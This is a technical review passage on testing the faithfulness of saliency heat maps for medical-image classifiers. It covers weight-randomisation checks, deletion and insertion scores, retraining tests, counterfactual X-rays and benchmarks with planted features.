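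The pass mark can't be the whole explanation, because the SSIM between the two maps of one patient still had to fall below it. This can happen even if the pattern of the map stays the same. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula for one window of two maps A and B:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

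Here μ is the average of a map in the window, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose random weights shrink every score to a tenth of its value but leave the pattern unchanged. If we ignore the constants, each factor is 0.2/1.01, so the SSIM is about 0.04, although the rank correlation is 1. The test result therefore depends partly on whether the researcher rescales the maps before comparing them, and different rescaling may be another reason why the two studies disagree.

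### The similarity measure decides the verdict

Cosine similarity is another common measure. It multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the maps:

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Suppose a map's scores for three patches are (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) before randomisation and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) afterwards. The cosine similarity is 2.98/3.02, or 0.99, so the map seems not to have changed. But the rank correlation is −1, because the order of the patches has reversed. Cosine similarity is high because all the scores are positive and close to their average.

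The same thing happens in real maps. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) describes a small transformer for medical images that computes its prediction from the scores of 196 patches. These scores are rescaled to give a built-in heat map. The study's seven datasets have no outlines or boxes, so Angelakis reports no localisation scores, but he could still do the weight check by computing maps for 28 images, four from each dataset, before and after replacing all the weights.

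| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in patch map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The two rollout methods combine attention weights across layers, and RISE covers random parts of the image and records the model's output. The last column is the fraction of the top 10% of patches that the two maps have in common, which would be about 0.10 for unrelated maps.

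The built-in map barely changed after randomisation when measured by cosine similarity, but its most important patches overlapped with the original ones about as little as randomly chosen patches would. Both figures are correct, because unrelated maps can still have a high cosine similarity. If the scores in each map vary by about 20% around their average, the similarity between two unrelated maps is 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96.

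The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Integrated gradients changed most by cosine similarity but ranked fifth out of six by overlap, while RISE ranked fifth by cosine similarity and first by overlap. Angelakis warns against using cosine similarity alone for smooth, positive maps. He also calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, but his figures for rank correlation and overlap contradict this. With only 28 images, small differences between the methods mean little, but the gap between 0.963 and 0.109 for the built-in map is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

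The earlier studies contain similar conflicts. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues passed Grad-CAM and failed guided backpropagation, although the SSIM of the two methods' maps stayed about equally high. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), a shorter paper by much the same group as the chest X-ray study, tested five methods. Using rank correlation and an overlap score, the group found that maps from plain gradients and smooth integrated gradients did not degrade significantly when they randomised an Inception v3 network trained on the RSNA pneumonia images. With SSIM and the new pass mark, both methods passed on the same dataset.

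In the shorter paper, the researchers also randomly flipped labels, retrained the network and compared how well the maps overlapped with the expert boxes. Grad-CAM was the most sensitive to both kinds of randomisation, while plain gradients, smooth integrated gradients and XRAI did not degrade significantly under either.

A researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results, and it should match how people will read the map. If clinicians look only at the brightest area, the overlap of the top 10% of pixels is more relevant than the order of thousands of faint ones. If the display shows only the size of the scores, the comparison should ignore their signs too. The researcher also needs a baseline for how similar unrelated maps are. Adebayo and colleagues compared real heat maps with random noise and got an average similarity below 0.005 on all four of their measures. Comparing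 maps from different patients, as in the chest X-ray study, gives a more realistic baseline because it accounts for the anatomy that all the images share.

### When the task causes the failure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a saliency method can fail a randomisation test because of the images rather than because it ignores the model. A picture of a handwritten digit, for example, contains nothing except the digit, so even a random network responds to it. A trained network also uses the digit, because it determines the label. Faithful maps of both networks would therefore highlight the same pixels.

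They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher tests it on. Their revised check therefore averages over several tasks that could have produced the same image:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x)

S(x; Mₜ) is the heat map of image x for a model trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map for a random model, and the last factor is the probability of the task given the image. A method that ignores the model gives zero for every image.

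Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should use a feature that a random network doesn't single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each network's maps highlighted the object it had to name. They got a similar result with pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label.

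Yona and Greenfeld rely mainly on example maps, but even a few clear examples disprove the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The examples don't show that the method is safe for X-rays. On the hand X-ray, its maps for the trained and random networks were virtually identical, so they couldn't reveal what the trained network had learned. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation has to depend on the model. They conclude that a careful version of the check may be too easy to pass, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass it and it gives no reason to prefer either.

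### Noise and unchanged layers

Binder and colleagues object to using the weight check to rank methods. They compared its results with those of tests that blur the areas a heat map ranks highest and measure how much the prediction falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in the blurring tests but did worse in the weight check.

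One cause is that noise lowers the similarity score. If the pixels of two maps are independent noise, their covariance σ_AB is close to zero, and so is the second factor of the SSIM formula. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given averages and non-negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected absolute SSIM. A map of pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect result on the randomisation test. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so part of the good results of plain gradients may come from noise rather than from a better description of the model.

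The other cause is that randomising the top layers changes the model less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the image, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave that part blank before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy the output of a layer past the next few layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the network's outputs before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not change much either.

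Even without skip connections, strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay important. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, one with values at least ten times as large as the other, and its weights are random with an average of zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03

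The random network will therefore usually depend most on the same bright or high-contrast areas as before.

The argument about unchanged lower layers doesn't apply once the whole network is random, which is the stage Arun and colleagues used for their verdicts. A map that changes little after complete randomisation is more suspicious than one that changes little after the first few steps. Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the check, but only as a yes/no test of whether randomisation affects the map. They advise against using the score to choose between two methods that both pass. They acknowledge that the blurring tests they compare it with are also imperfect, because blurring produces unusual images and different ways of altering an image give different results.

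### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes to the weight check. The smooth version reduces the effect of noise by sampling, so that a method gets less credit for being noisy. The efficient version avoids similarity measures altogether. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which used the efficient version on satellite and aerial images, gives the formula as

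score = [ξ(random) − ξ(trained)] / ξ(trained)

where ξ is the complexity of the map. A common choice for ξ is entropy, which is low if a few pixels have most of the total score and high if all pixels share it equally. Suppose the trained network gives four patches the scores (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the random one gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, so the score is 0.47. An edge detector gives the same map both times and scores zero.

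The efficient version also takes less computing, because it skips the steps between the trained network and the fully random one. *REPEAT* (2024), a study of uncertainty in explanations, uses it for that reason. Hedström and colleagues report in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), an earlier version of their work, that both changes made the check more reliable.

However, the efficient version has its own weakness, because entropy ignores where the high scores are. If the random network gives the scores (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is the same as for the trained network and the test result is zero, even though the map could have moved from the left lung to the right. Using entropy together with the overlap of the top 10% would catch this case.

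### Why a pass proves little

Suppose a program adds up a classifier's weights, uses the sum to seed a random number generator, and fills the heat map with the generated numbers. The same classifier always gets the same map, but changing its weights, either directly or by retraining it on shuffled labels, changes the seed and produces a completely different map. The program would therefore pass both checks with nearly perfect scores, although its maps contain no information about which parts of the image affect the prediction.

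The program would fail the repeatability test from the chest X-ray study, because it would produce unrelated maps for two separately trained networks. But a faithful method could also fail if the two networks relied on different features.

Real methods can pass both checks and still mislead in less obvious ways. Plain gradients passed both in 2018, although they miss features that have already raised the prediction to its maximum. Randomising the weights would change the map but would not show which features the original map had left out.

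Passing the test is therefore at most a necessary condition for a map to be faithful, and only when the randomised classifier relies on different parts of the image from the trained one. If a map fails when the task is well chosen, the whole network is randomised and the maps are compared with a sensible measure, that is good evidence that it shows mostly the image and little of what the classifier learned.

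## Changing the image and measuring the prediction

Randomising a classifier's weights can show that a heat map reflects little of what the classifier learned, but it can't show whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. Perturbation tests measure that effect by removing or altering part of an image, running the same classifier again and recording how much its output changes. They don't require outlines of the disease, and the simplest don't require disease labels either.

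Blanking out pixels is the least demanding method because it needs only extra runs of the classifier. Retraining the classifier on blanked images takes many times more computation. Counterfactual images, which are realistic versions of an image altered to change the classifier's prediction, usually require a second network to produce them and clinicians to interpret them.

### Deletion and insertion

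In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores as an alternative to comparing heat maps with boxes drawn by people, because that comparison penalises a heat map that correctly highlights a shortcut the classifier uses.

The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Rank the pixels, or small patches of them, by their value in the heat map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a fill, such as uniform grey, and record the prediction.
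3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the predictions against the fraction removed and compute the area under the curve.

With K equal steps, and pₖ as the prediction after step k,

area = (1/K) × Σₖ₌₁ᴷ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ) / 2

A low deletion area is good because it means the prediction fell early. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. It uses the same formula, but a high area is good.

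Suppose an X-ray consists of four patches. One contains a chest tube, one contains the edge of a collapsed lung, and the other two contain nothing relevant. An invented classifier for pneumothorax computes the logit

z = −2 + 3 × (tube visible) + 1 × (lung edge visible)

where each bracket is 1 or 0. Its prediction is 0.88 with both features, 0.73 with only the tube, 0.27 with only the lung edge and 0.12 with neither.

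| Order of removal | Predictions from intact to empty image | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, lung edge, others | 0.88, 0.27, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lung edge, tube, others | 0.88, 0.73, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Random (average of all 24 orders) | 0.88, 0.69, 0.50, 0.31, 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The map that ranks the tube highest scores best on both measures, although a radiologist would prefer the map that ranks the lung edge highest. This is the correct result for a test of faithfulness, because this classifier depends mostly on the tube.

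The deletion areas mean little without the random ranking for comparison. Every map gets a high area if the classifier keeps predicting "pneumothorax" until half the image has been replaced, and a low one if the prediction drops sharply at the first grey patch. If a map has a lower deletion area than the random ranking, replacing its top pixels with this particular fill lowers this prediction faster than replacing arbitrary pixels does.

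### What replaces the removed pixels

Removing a pixel from an image requires choosing a brightness to replace it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices for a reference image in attribution: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or a blurred copy. It also lists perturbed images that no longer resemble real data among the common causes of failure.

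This is known as the off-distribution problem, and it also affects occlusion maps. Some of the drop in the output may come from the grey square itself and not from hiding the lung. A black patch over the lung could even look like a pneumothorax and raise the prediction, and a pale one could look like consolidation.

Petsiuk and colleagues describe the same problem in photographs. If the restored pixels happen to form an oval on a plain background, the classifier may predict "balloon". They therefore insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image, which avoids sharp edges around the restored area. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. A researcher who follows this advice computes the insertion and deletion scores with different fills.

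*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion for a related reason. The early steps of deletion use images close to the original, while insertion starts from an image far from it (entirely black, in that study). The choice also affects which kind of map scores better. On 1,000 photographs, a sharper version of the same map did better on deletion, and a more spread-out version did better on insertion.

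### A random mask on chest X-rays

Such a test can go badly on medical images, as Brima and Atemkeng (2024) showed in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*. They evaluated heat maps of classifiers for brain tumours and COVID-19. The COVID-19 collection had 19,820 chest X-rays with labels but no outlines.

They used a variant of insertion. Starting from a completely blurred image, they restored the pixels that a heat map ranked highest and recorded the classifier's probability for the class. They plotted this probability against the information content of the partly restored image, measured by the entropy of its brightness values, rather than against the number of pixels restored. A larger area under this curve is better.

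| Map | Area, chest X-rays |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Random mask | 0.683 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.639 |
| XRAI | 0.610 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.493 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.491 |

The random mask beat five of the seven methods. On the brain scans it beat all seven, with 0.705 against 0.579 for the best method, ScoreCAM. Judging by eye, the researchers had found the maps from ScoreCAM, XRAI, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ the most focused and clinically interpretable, but these four came last on the chest X-rays.

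Brima and Atemkeng suggest that the random mask may have kept some critical regions by chance. Chance could explain a result on one image, but it is a less likely explanation for the brain figure, which combines more than 1,300 samples. A likelier reason is that randomly scattered pixels restore a little detail across the whole image, which may be enough for the classifier to recognise it, while a compact blob leaves everything outside it blurred. The test would then favour scattered maps over compact ones, as in *Making Sense of Dependence*.

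Brima and Atemkeng also plotted accuracy in place of probability. On the chest X-rays, XRAI scored 0.055 and the other methods scored 0.000. They consider these results consistent with their visual impressions, but the measure can't rank the methods when nearly all of them score zero. They advise caution with the probability curves and recommend combining measurements with visual inspection. This doesn't settle the conflict for the chest X-rays, because without outlines, inspection shows only which maps look plausible to the viewer.

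The problem persists in newer networks. Angelakis included random maps when he tested the small transformer whose built-in heat map changed little by cosine similarity. Across 1,200 explanations from seven medical datasets, the random maps had an insertion area of 0.376, where higher is better, while Grad-CAM and the built-in map both scored 0.364. On deletion, where lower is better, all the methods beat the random maps, which again scored 0.376. Grad-CAM scored 0.341, and the best method, gradient attention rollout, scored 0.279.

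These classifiers learned from only 50 images per class and some were poor, so some of the predictions that the heat maps were meant to explain were close to guesses. Still, without the random maps, a researcher could not have known that an insertion area of 0.364 was worse than chance.

### Disease in both lungs

Blanking one region at a time also fails when another region carries the same evidence. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and the classifier returns 0.95 if it detects the disease in both, 0.93 if it detects it in only one, and 0.05 if it detects it in neither. Covering the left lung lowers the prediction by 0.02, and so does covering the right. An occlusion map would show almost nothing, although the prediction depends entirely on the lungs.

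Deletion partly solves this because it keeps the earlier patches covered. Suppose again that there are four patches, two of them diseased, one in each lung. A map that ranks both diseased patches at the top has a deletion area of 0.38. A map that ranks the left one first but the right one last has an area of 0.82, because the prediction stays at 0.93 until the final step. The two maps have nearly the same insertion area, 0.83 and 0.82, because one diseased lung is enough to restore the prediction. A map can therefore score well on insertion by ranking just enough evidence for the prediction first, but it has to rank all of the evidence early to score well on deletion.

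In Angelakis's deletion test, occlusion scored 0.302 and did worse than gradient attention rollout, even though occlusion measures the effect of covering each patch and rollout never covers one. This suggests that interactions between regions matter in practice. A researcher who suspects that two regions carry the same evidence can cover them separately and then together. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the classifier was relying on each region when the other was covered.

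### High scores by another route

A heat map that scores well can still misrepresent how the classifier reached its original answer. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed this with photographs by building heat maps that directly optimised the insertion score. These maps had the highest insertion scores in the study, but they were fragmented and noisy, and the procedure could produce the target prediction even from an all-black image.

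To find out what was happening inside the network, they switched off its internal channels (the feature maps that Grad-CAM also uses) one at a time. At each step they chose the channel whose loss most reduced the prediction for the intact photograph, and they stopped when the prediction had fallen below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off:

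ρ = insertion area with the channels off / insertion area with the channels on

If the restored pixels had worked through the same channels as the intact photograph, ρ should have been low. It was between 0.79 and 0.82, so about four-fifths of the score came through different channels.

Zhang and McMillan designed these maps to exploit the test, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary methods have the same problem on X-rays. But it gives developers a reason not to train or select an attribution method on its insertion score alone. The researchers' remedy is to block changes that push the internal values away from those for the intact image, which lowers the insertion score somewhat.

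### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that addresses the off-distribution problem by including blanked images in the training data. According to Angelakis, retraining shows whether the pixels a map identifies carry predictive information.

The researcher computes heat maps for all training and test images, then blanks the top-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 10%. The researcher trains a new network on the blanked training images with their original labels and measures its accuracy on the blanked test images. Doing the same with randomly chosen pixels gives the baseline. If blanking the highlighted pixels lowers accuracy more than blanking random ones, the highlighted pixels carry information about the label.

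Because the new network has seen blanked patches throughout its training, a drop in accuracy is much less likely to be a reaction to the patches themselves. But retraining adds computing time. Testing five attribution methods at four removal levels, with three repeats each, takes 60 training runs, and the random baseline takes another 12.

However, this test measures the accuracy of the retrained network, not the one that the heat maps explain. In the earlier invented test set, the tube detector and the lung detector were each right 94% of the time. A faithful map of the tube detector highlights the tubes. If the researcher blanks them and retrains, the new network can learn to detect the collapsed lung and still be right 94% of the time, so the faithful map looks no better than a random one.

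Retraining measures label information that the rest of the image can't replace, so shortcuts spread across the whole image are hard to catch this way. When Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into 49 regions, most regions alone were enough to identify the hospital, so blanking a few would leave the shortcut intact.

The blanked area can also reveal the label. If the researcher replaces a tube with a grey strip of the same shape, the new network can learn that a long grey strip means pneumothorax. Accuracy again stays high although the map was right. Square patches hide the tube's shape but not its position. A useful control is to train a network on the masks without the X-rays. If it can predict the labels, the masks leak information and the main result is unreliable.

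The test is therefore informative only when removing the marked pixels lowers accuracy clearly more than removing random ones. Even then, it doesn't show that the original classifier used the marked pixels, because a map that marked the diseased area would also produce this result, even if the classifier had ignored that area.

### Making a counterfactual image

A grey square hides part of the lung without showing what would be there if the patient were healthy. A counterfactual image fills that area with realistic anatomy. It can also show changes that a heat map cannot, such as a smaller heart or a paler image overall.

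Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, describe one of the simplest ways to make such images for chest X-rays. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image and rebuild it. The encoder E turns the X-ray x into a short list of numbers, z = E(x) (here z is not the logit), and the decoder D turns the list back into an image. For a classifier f, the method computes how each number in the list affects the prediction and shifts the list in that direction:

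z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x′_λ = D(z_λ)

A positive λ raises the prediction and a negative λ lowers it. Cohen and colleagues searched for values of λ that lowered the prediction by 30% and raised it by 5%, then joined the resulting images into a short animation. They also produced an ordinary heat map by recording each pixel's largest change from the unshifted reconstruction.

Changing the X-ray's pixels directly along the gradient would also change the prediction, but the alterations would be too small to see. The decoder prevents this because it has learned to produce only images that resemble X-rays. However, the explanation can then show only what the decoder is able to reproduce. Small features such as the ribs disappeared when the list of numbers encoding the X-ray was too short, while a long list made the changes spotty and seemingly unrelated to the disease. Cohen and colleagues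 settled on 4,608 numbers.

The latent-shift study tested three published classifiers. When one of them was randomised layer by layer, the latent-shift maps lost their correlation with the originals faster than maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did. The latent-shift maps matched expert regions about as poorly as the maps from those methods. For pneumothorax, they had IoUs of 0.02 and 0.03 on two classifiers with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.67, respectively.

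Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, then judged 240 positive predictions by one of the classifiers, half of them false. They saw each case once with the three conventional maps and once with the latent-shift map and animation, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. Their confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher with latent shift than with the conventional maps (p = 0.01). The researchers had expected confidence in false positives to fall, but it was 0.04 points higher, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.57).

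The radiologists' comments were more useful for finding a shortcut. One radiologist was sure that the model sometimes predicted a pneumothorax "just because there is a chest tube". Cohen and colleagues think the 224 by 224 pixel resolution was too low to show the fine signs at the edge of the lung.

According to a table in the appendix, compressing and rebuilding an X-ray without any shift lowered the prediction by an average of 0.12 for images with a positive label and 0.04 for those with a negative one. For one classifier, the average prediction on images with fluid around the lungs fell from 0.54 to 0.32. A researcher who compares the counterfactual with the original X-ray would attribute this drop to the removal of the disease, so the fair comparison is with the unshifted reconstruction.

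Small findings are still difficult for simple autoencoders. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) shifted the compressed description of a chest X-ray along a direction representing a clinical concept chosen by the user. This worked well for an enlarged heart but less well for atelectasis, partly because the autoencoder did not reproduce small details accurately enough.

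Newer generators may help. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapted a large pretrained image generator to radiology, confined its edits to small areas, and tested it on three chest X-ray datasets. They report sounder counterfactuals than those from existing methods, and they used the images to detect a shortcut in a classifier and then reduce it.

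### Auditing skin-lesion classifiers with dermatologists

The most thorough medical audit of this kind is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), which examined five skin cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps. Three members of the team had earlier exposed the shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers.

Each classifier had a separate generator trained on each of two datasets, one of magnified images taken with a dermatoscope and one of ordinary photographs. From each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, not with the original. If the generator blurs or brightens everything it produces, both versions have the same flaw, so the dermatologists don't mistake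 it for a reason behind the prediction.

The team first discarded pairs whose images fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold or contained visible artefacts. Two dermatologists then independently reviewed thousands of images in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. They noted which image in each pair looked more like a melanoma and described every difference in their own words. A fixed list of features would have made the differences easier to count, but it could have missed a shortcut that nobody expected.

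Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and it nearly always went with a malignant prediction, as it does for dermatologists. The exception was a classifier tested on dermatoscope images, which it had not been trained on. Other differences were outside the lesion, in the colour and texture of the surrounding skin, brown spots and hair, and their effects often varied between classifiers.

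The pairs suggested that a pinker image made one classifier more likely to predict "benign" and another more likely to predict "malignant". The team checked this with a much simpler edit. They used ordinary software, which can change an image's colour and nothing else, to shift the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by set amounts. The predictions moved in the expected directions, and one classifier's output fell by up to 0.17. This is stronger evidence than the counterfactuals alone because it doesn't depend on the generator or on anyone's description.

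Few of the other findings allow such a check. For example, no existing tool could reliably add or remove an irregular pigment pattern without altering something else. Darker surrounding skin often went with a malignant prediction, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin, but the generator may have mixed skin tone with lighting, and DeGrave and colleagues couldn't separate the two. They also warn that how often a feature appears in the pairs doesn't measure how strongly it affects a classifier, since dermatologists may overlook a subtle change with a large effect.

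The audit can't show why a classifier relies on a feature. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the study, suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. Testing this would require the training images and their labels. In the dermatoscope pairs, hair was usually associated with benign predictions, so the explanation can't apply in every case.

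### Checking a counterfactual without a healthy original

For most patients with a disease, no X-ray exists that shows the same person at the same moment without it, so researchers can't check a counterfactual image against a real one and have to test its properties separately.

The easiest property to test is whether the prediction changes, but a change doesn't show which part of the edit caused it. Suppose a generator was trained on data in which chest tubes and pneumothorax occur together. When it is used to make a healthy version of the four-patch X-ray, it re-expands the lung and removes the tube, and the prediction falls from 0.88 to 0.12. Most of the drop comes from removing the tube, which alone would have lowered the prediction to 0.27, while re-expanding only the lung would have lowered it to 0.73. A radiologist who sees the healthy lung may still conclude that the classifier detected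 the collapsed one.

A generator can also change features that the classifier doesn't use. If an enlarged heart often accompanies fluid around the lungs in the training data, the generator may shrink the heart while it removes the fluid, even if heart size has no effect on the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues found that the earlier version of their generator could alter irrelevant features, and they changed its training to discourage this. Even a feature that does affect the output may not be a sign of disease, because it may be a suppressor.

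The remedy in both cases is to make the changes one at a time. If the edited X-ray differs from the reconstruction in the lung and the tube, the researcher can copy only the lung from one to the other and run the classifier, then repeat the test with only the tube. The pasted edges can bring back the off-distribution problem, so the researcher also copies patches of the same size from elsewhere in the image as a control.

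The realism of altered images needs a separate test. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which medical students and doctors complete 18 trials. In each trial, they see two X-rays of the same patient, one real and one altered to show a different condition. If they can't pick out the altered X-ray more often than chance, the altered images are realistic enough to fool them, but may still show the wrong change. Radiologists who don't know the purpose of the edit should therefore also record which diseases they see and whether anything else differs.

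Researchers disagree about how much realism matters. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most informative image for an audit is one close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if it isn't the most realistic. Its method uses no generator, so a generator's biases can't affect the result. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) aims for plausibility instead. It trains a generator on tuberculosis and brain tumour images and takes the difference between the original and the counterfactual as the explanation. The choice between these approaches should depend on the claim being tested. A small, odd-looking edit can prove that a classifier is sensitive to something, but only realistic edits show how it is likely to behave on patients' images.

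### What paired scans could add

Some patients have X-rays from before and after an illness, which could provide a partial check. The CheXpert training set averages about 3.5 images per patient, though some are different views from one examination. A researcher could find patients whose label changes from "yes" to "no", generate a healthy version of the earlier X-ray and compare it with the real later one. If the heart is smaller in the generated X-ray but stayed the same size in the real one, the generator has probably changed too much.

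Pairs of X-rays from the same patient can also test the classifier without a generator. After treatment for a pneumothorax, the lung may have re-expanded while the chest tube is still in place. If the prediction stays high on the second X-ray, the tube is a likely reason. A later pair, in which the lung is normal in both images and only the tube has been removed, would test this more directly.

Real pairs, however, differ in more than the disease. The patient may have been lying down for one X-ray and standing for the other, the exposure may have changed, and other illnesses may have come or gone. Sick patients have more X-rays than healthy ones, so the pairs don't represent everyone the classifier will be used on. The labels often don't match the images, so a radiologist would have to confirm that the disease is visible in one image and absent from the other, but wouldn't have to outline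 it.

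## Building test images with a known answer

For a real X-ray, there is no record of which pixels a heat map should mark. Researchers can avoid this problem by making their own test images with a planted ground truth. They insert a feature where they choose and let it determine the label, so they know where the evidence for the label is.

### How to plant a feature

Suppose a researcher has several thousand chest X-rays of healthy patients. The test takes five steps:

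1. Pick half of the images at random, draw a small pale spot somewhere in the lungs of each, and save its position.
2. Label the images with a spot "yes" and the rest "no".
3. Train a classifier on the images and labels, without the saved positions.
4. Check that it classifies new images accurately.
5. Compute heat maps for new images that contain a spot, and measure how well they match the saved positions.

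The last step uses the same localisation scores as a comparison with expert regions, but nobody has to judge where the spot ends, and researchers can make the test set as large as they like. With 10,000 images, the margin of error on a hit rate of 0.5 is about 0.01.

However, the test needs a new classifier, because a hospital's pneumonia classifier has never learned to detect pale spots. The result therefore shows how an attribution method performs on a substitute classifier. It can't confirm that a particular pneumonia heat map is correct.

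The test also assumes that no other feature separates the two classes. Picking the images at random prevents systematic differences between patients, but the editing can leave traces. If the software compresses only the edited images when it saves them, a classifier can get every label right from compression marks that cover the whole picture. A faithful heat map would then highlight those marks and get a bad score. To prevent this, the researcher can process both classes in the same way, for instance by cutting out a patch of each "no" image and pasting it back unchanged. As a check, the researcher can cover the spots, cover patches of the same size in the "no" images, and train another classifier, which should do no better than chance.

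Accuracy matters because a heat map can't be expected to mark a spot that the classifier missed. With two equally common classes, a classifier that recognises 60% of the images and guesses on the rest is right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct answers are guesses.

### Simple shapes on noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted T-shaped and L-shaped figures, like the pieces in the game Tetris, in images of 64 by 64 pixels. In most of their tasks, they added the shape to a background:

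image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

A larger α makes the shape easier to see. The values of α were chosen so that the classifiers averaged at least 80% accuracy. The four tasks differ in how the shapes determine the label.

| Task | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes and places, but multiplied into the background |
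| Moving | A T or an L at any position, in any of four rotations |
| XOR | Both shapes appear in every image; the label depends on whether they are both bright or both dark, or one of each |

The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and ordinary photographs converted to greyscale. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on up to three kinds of classifier. They scored only images that every classifier for the task got right, which removes many lucky guesses.

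Most heat maps matched the shapes less well on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors, which smoothing creates by making background pixels resemble their neighbours. If a classifier uses suppressors, a faithful map of it would get a lower score.

In the moving and XOR tasks on smoothed noise, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods, although the classifiers were right on at least 99.5% of the images. Smoothed noise has no sharp edges, so the planted shape is easy to find without knowing the label or the classifier. Tests with planted features therefore need an edge filter as a baseline, because a method that beats a random map but not the filter may only be finding edges.

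### When the classifier uses part of the planted region

In the linear task, Clark and colleagues count both the T's position and the L's position as informative, because the absence of a T identifies the class as well as the presence of an L does. But a classifier can get every label right by checking only the top left corner, and a faithful map of that classifier marks only that corner. Each shape covers 256 pixels before blurring, so the planted region has 512. If the map's 512 highest pixels include the 256 at the top left and others scattered elsewhere, the faithful map scores only about 0.5, because about half of those pixels lie outside the region.

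Clark and colleagues accept that such a map is equally correct and say that their scores give less weight to missing pixels than to false ones. One of these scores measures how far a map's values would have to move to match the planted region, as a fraction of the image diagonal. If the two shapes are 45 pixels apart, half of the values have to move that far and the score falls from 1 to about 0.75, so this score reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it.

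The XOR task is better in this respect. A classifier that uses only one of the shapes is right half the time, so high accuracy proves that it uses both, though it may use only a corner of each.

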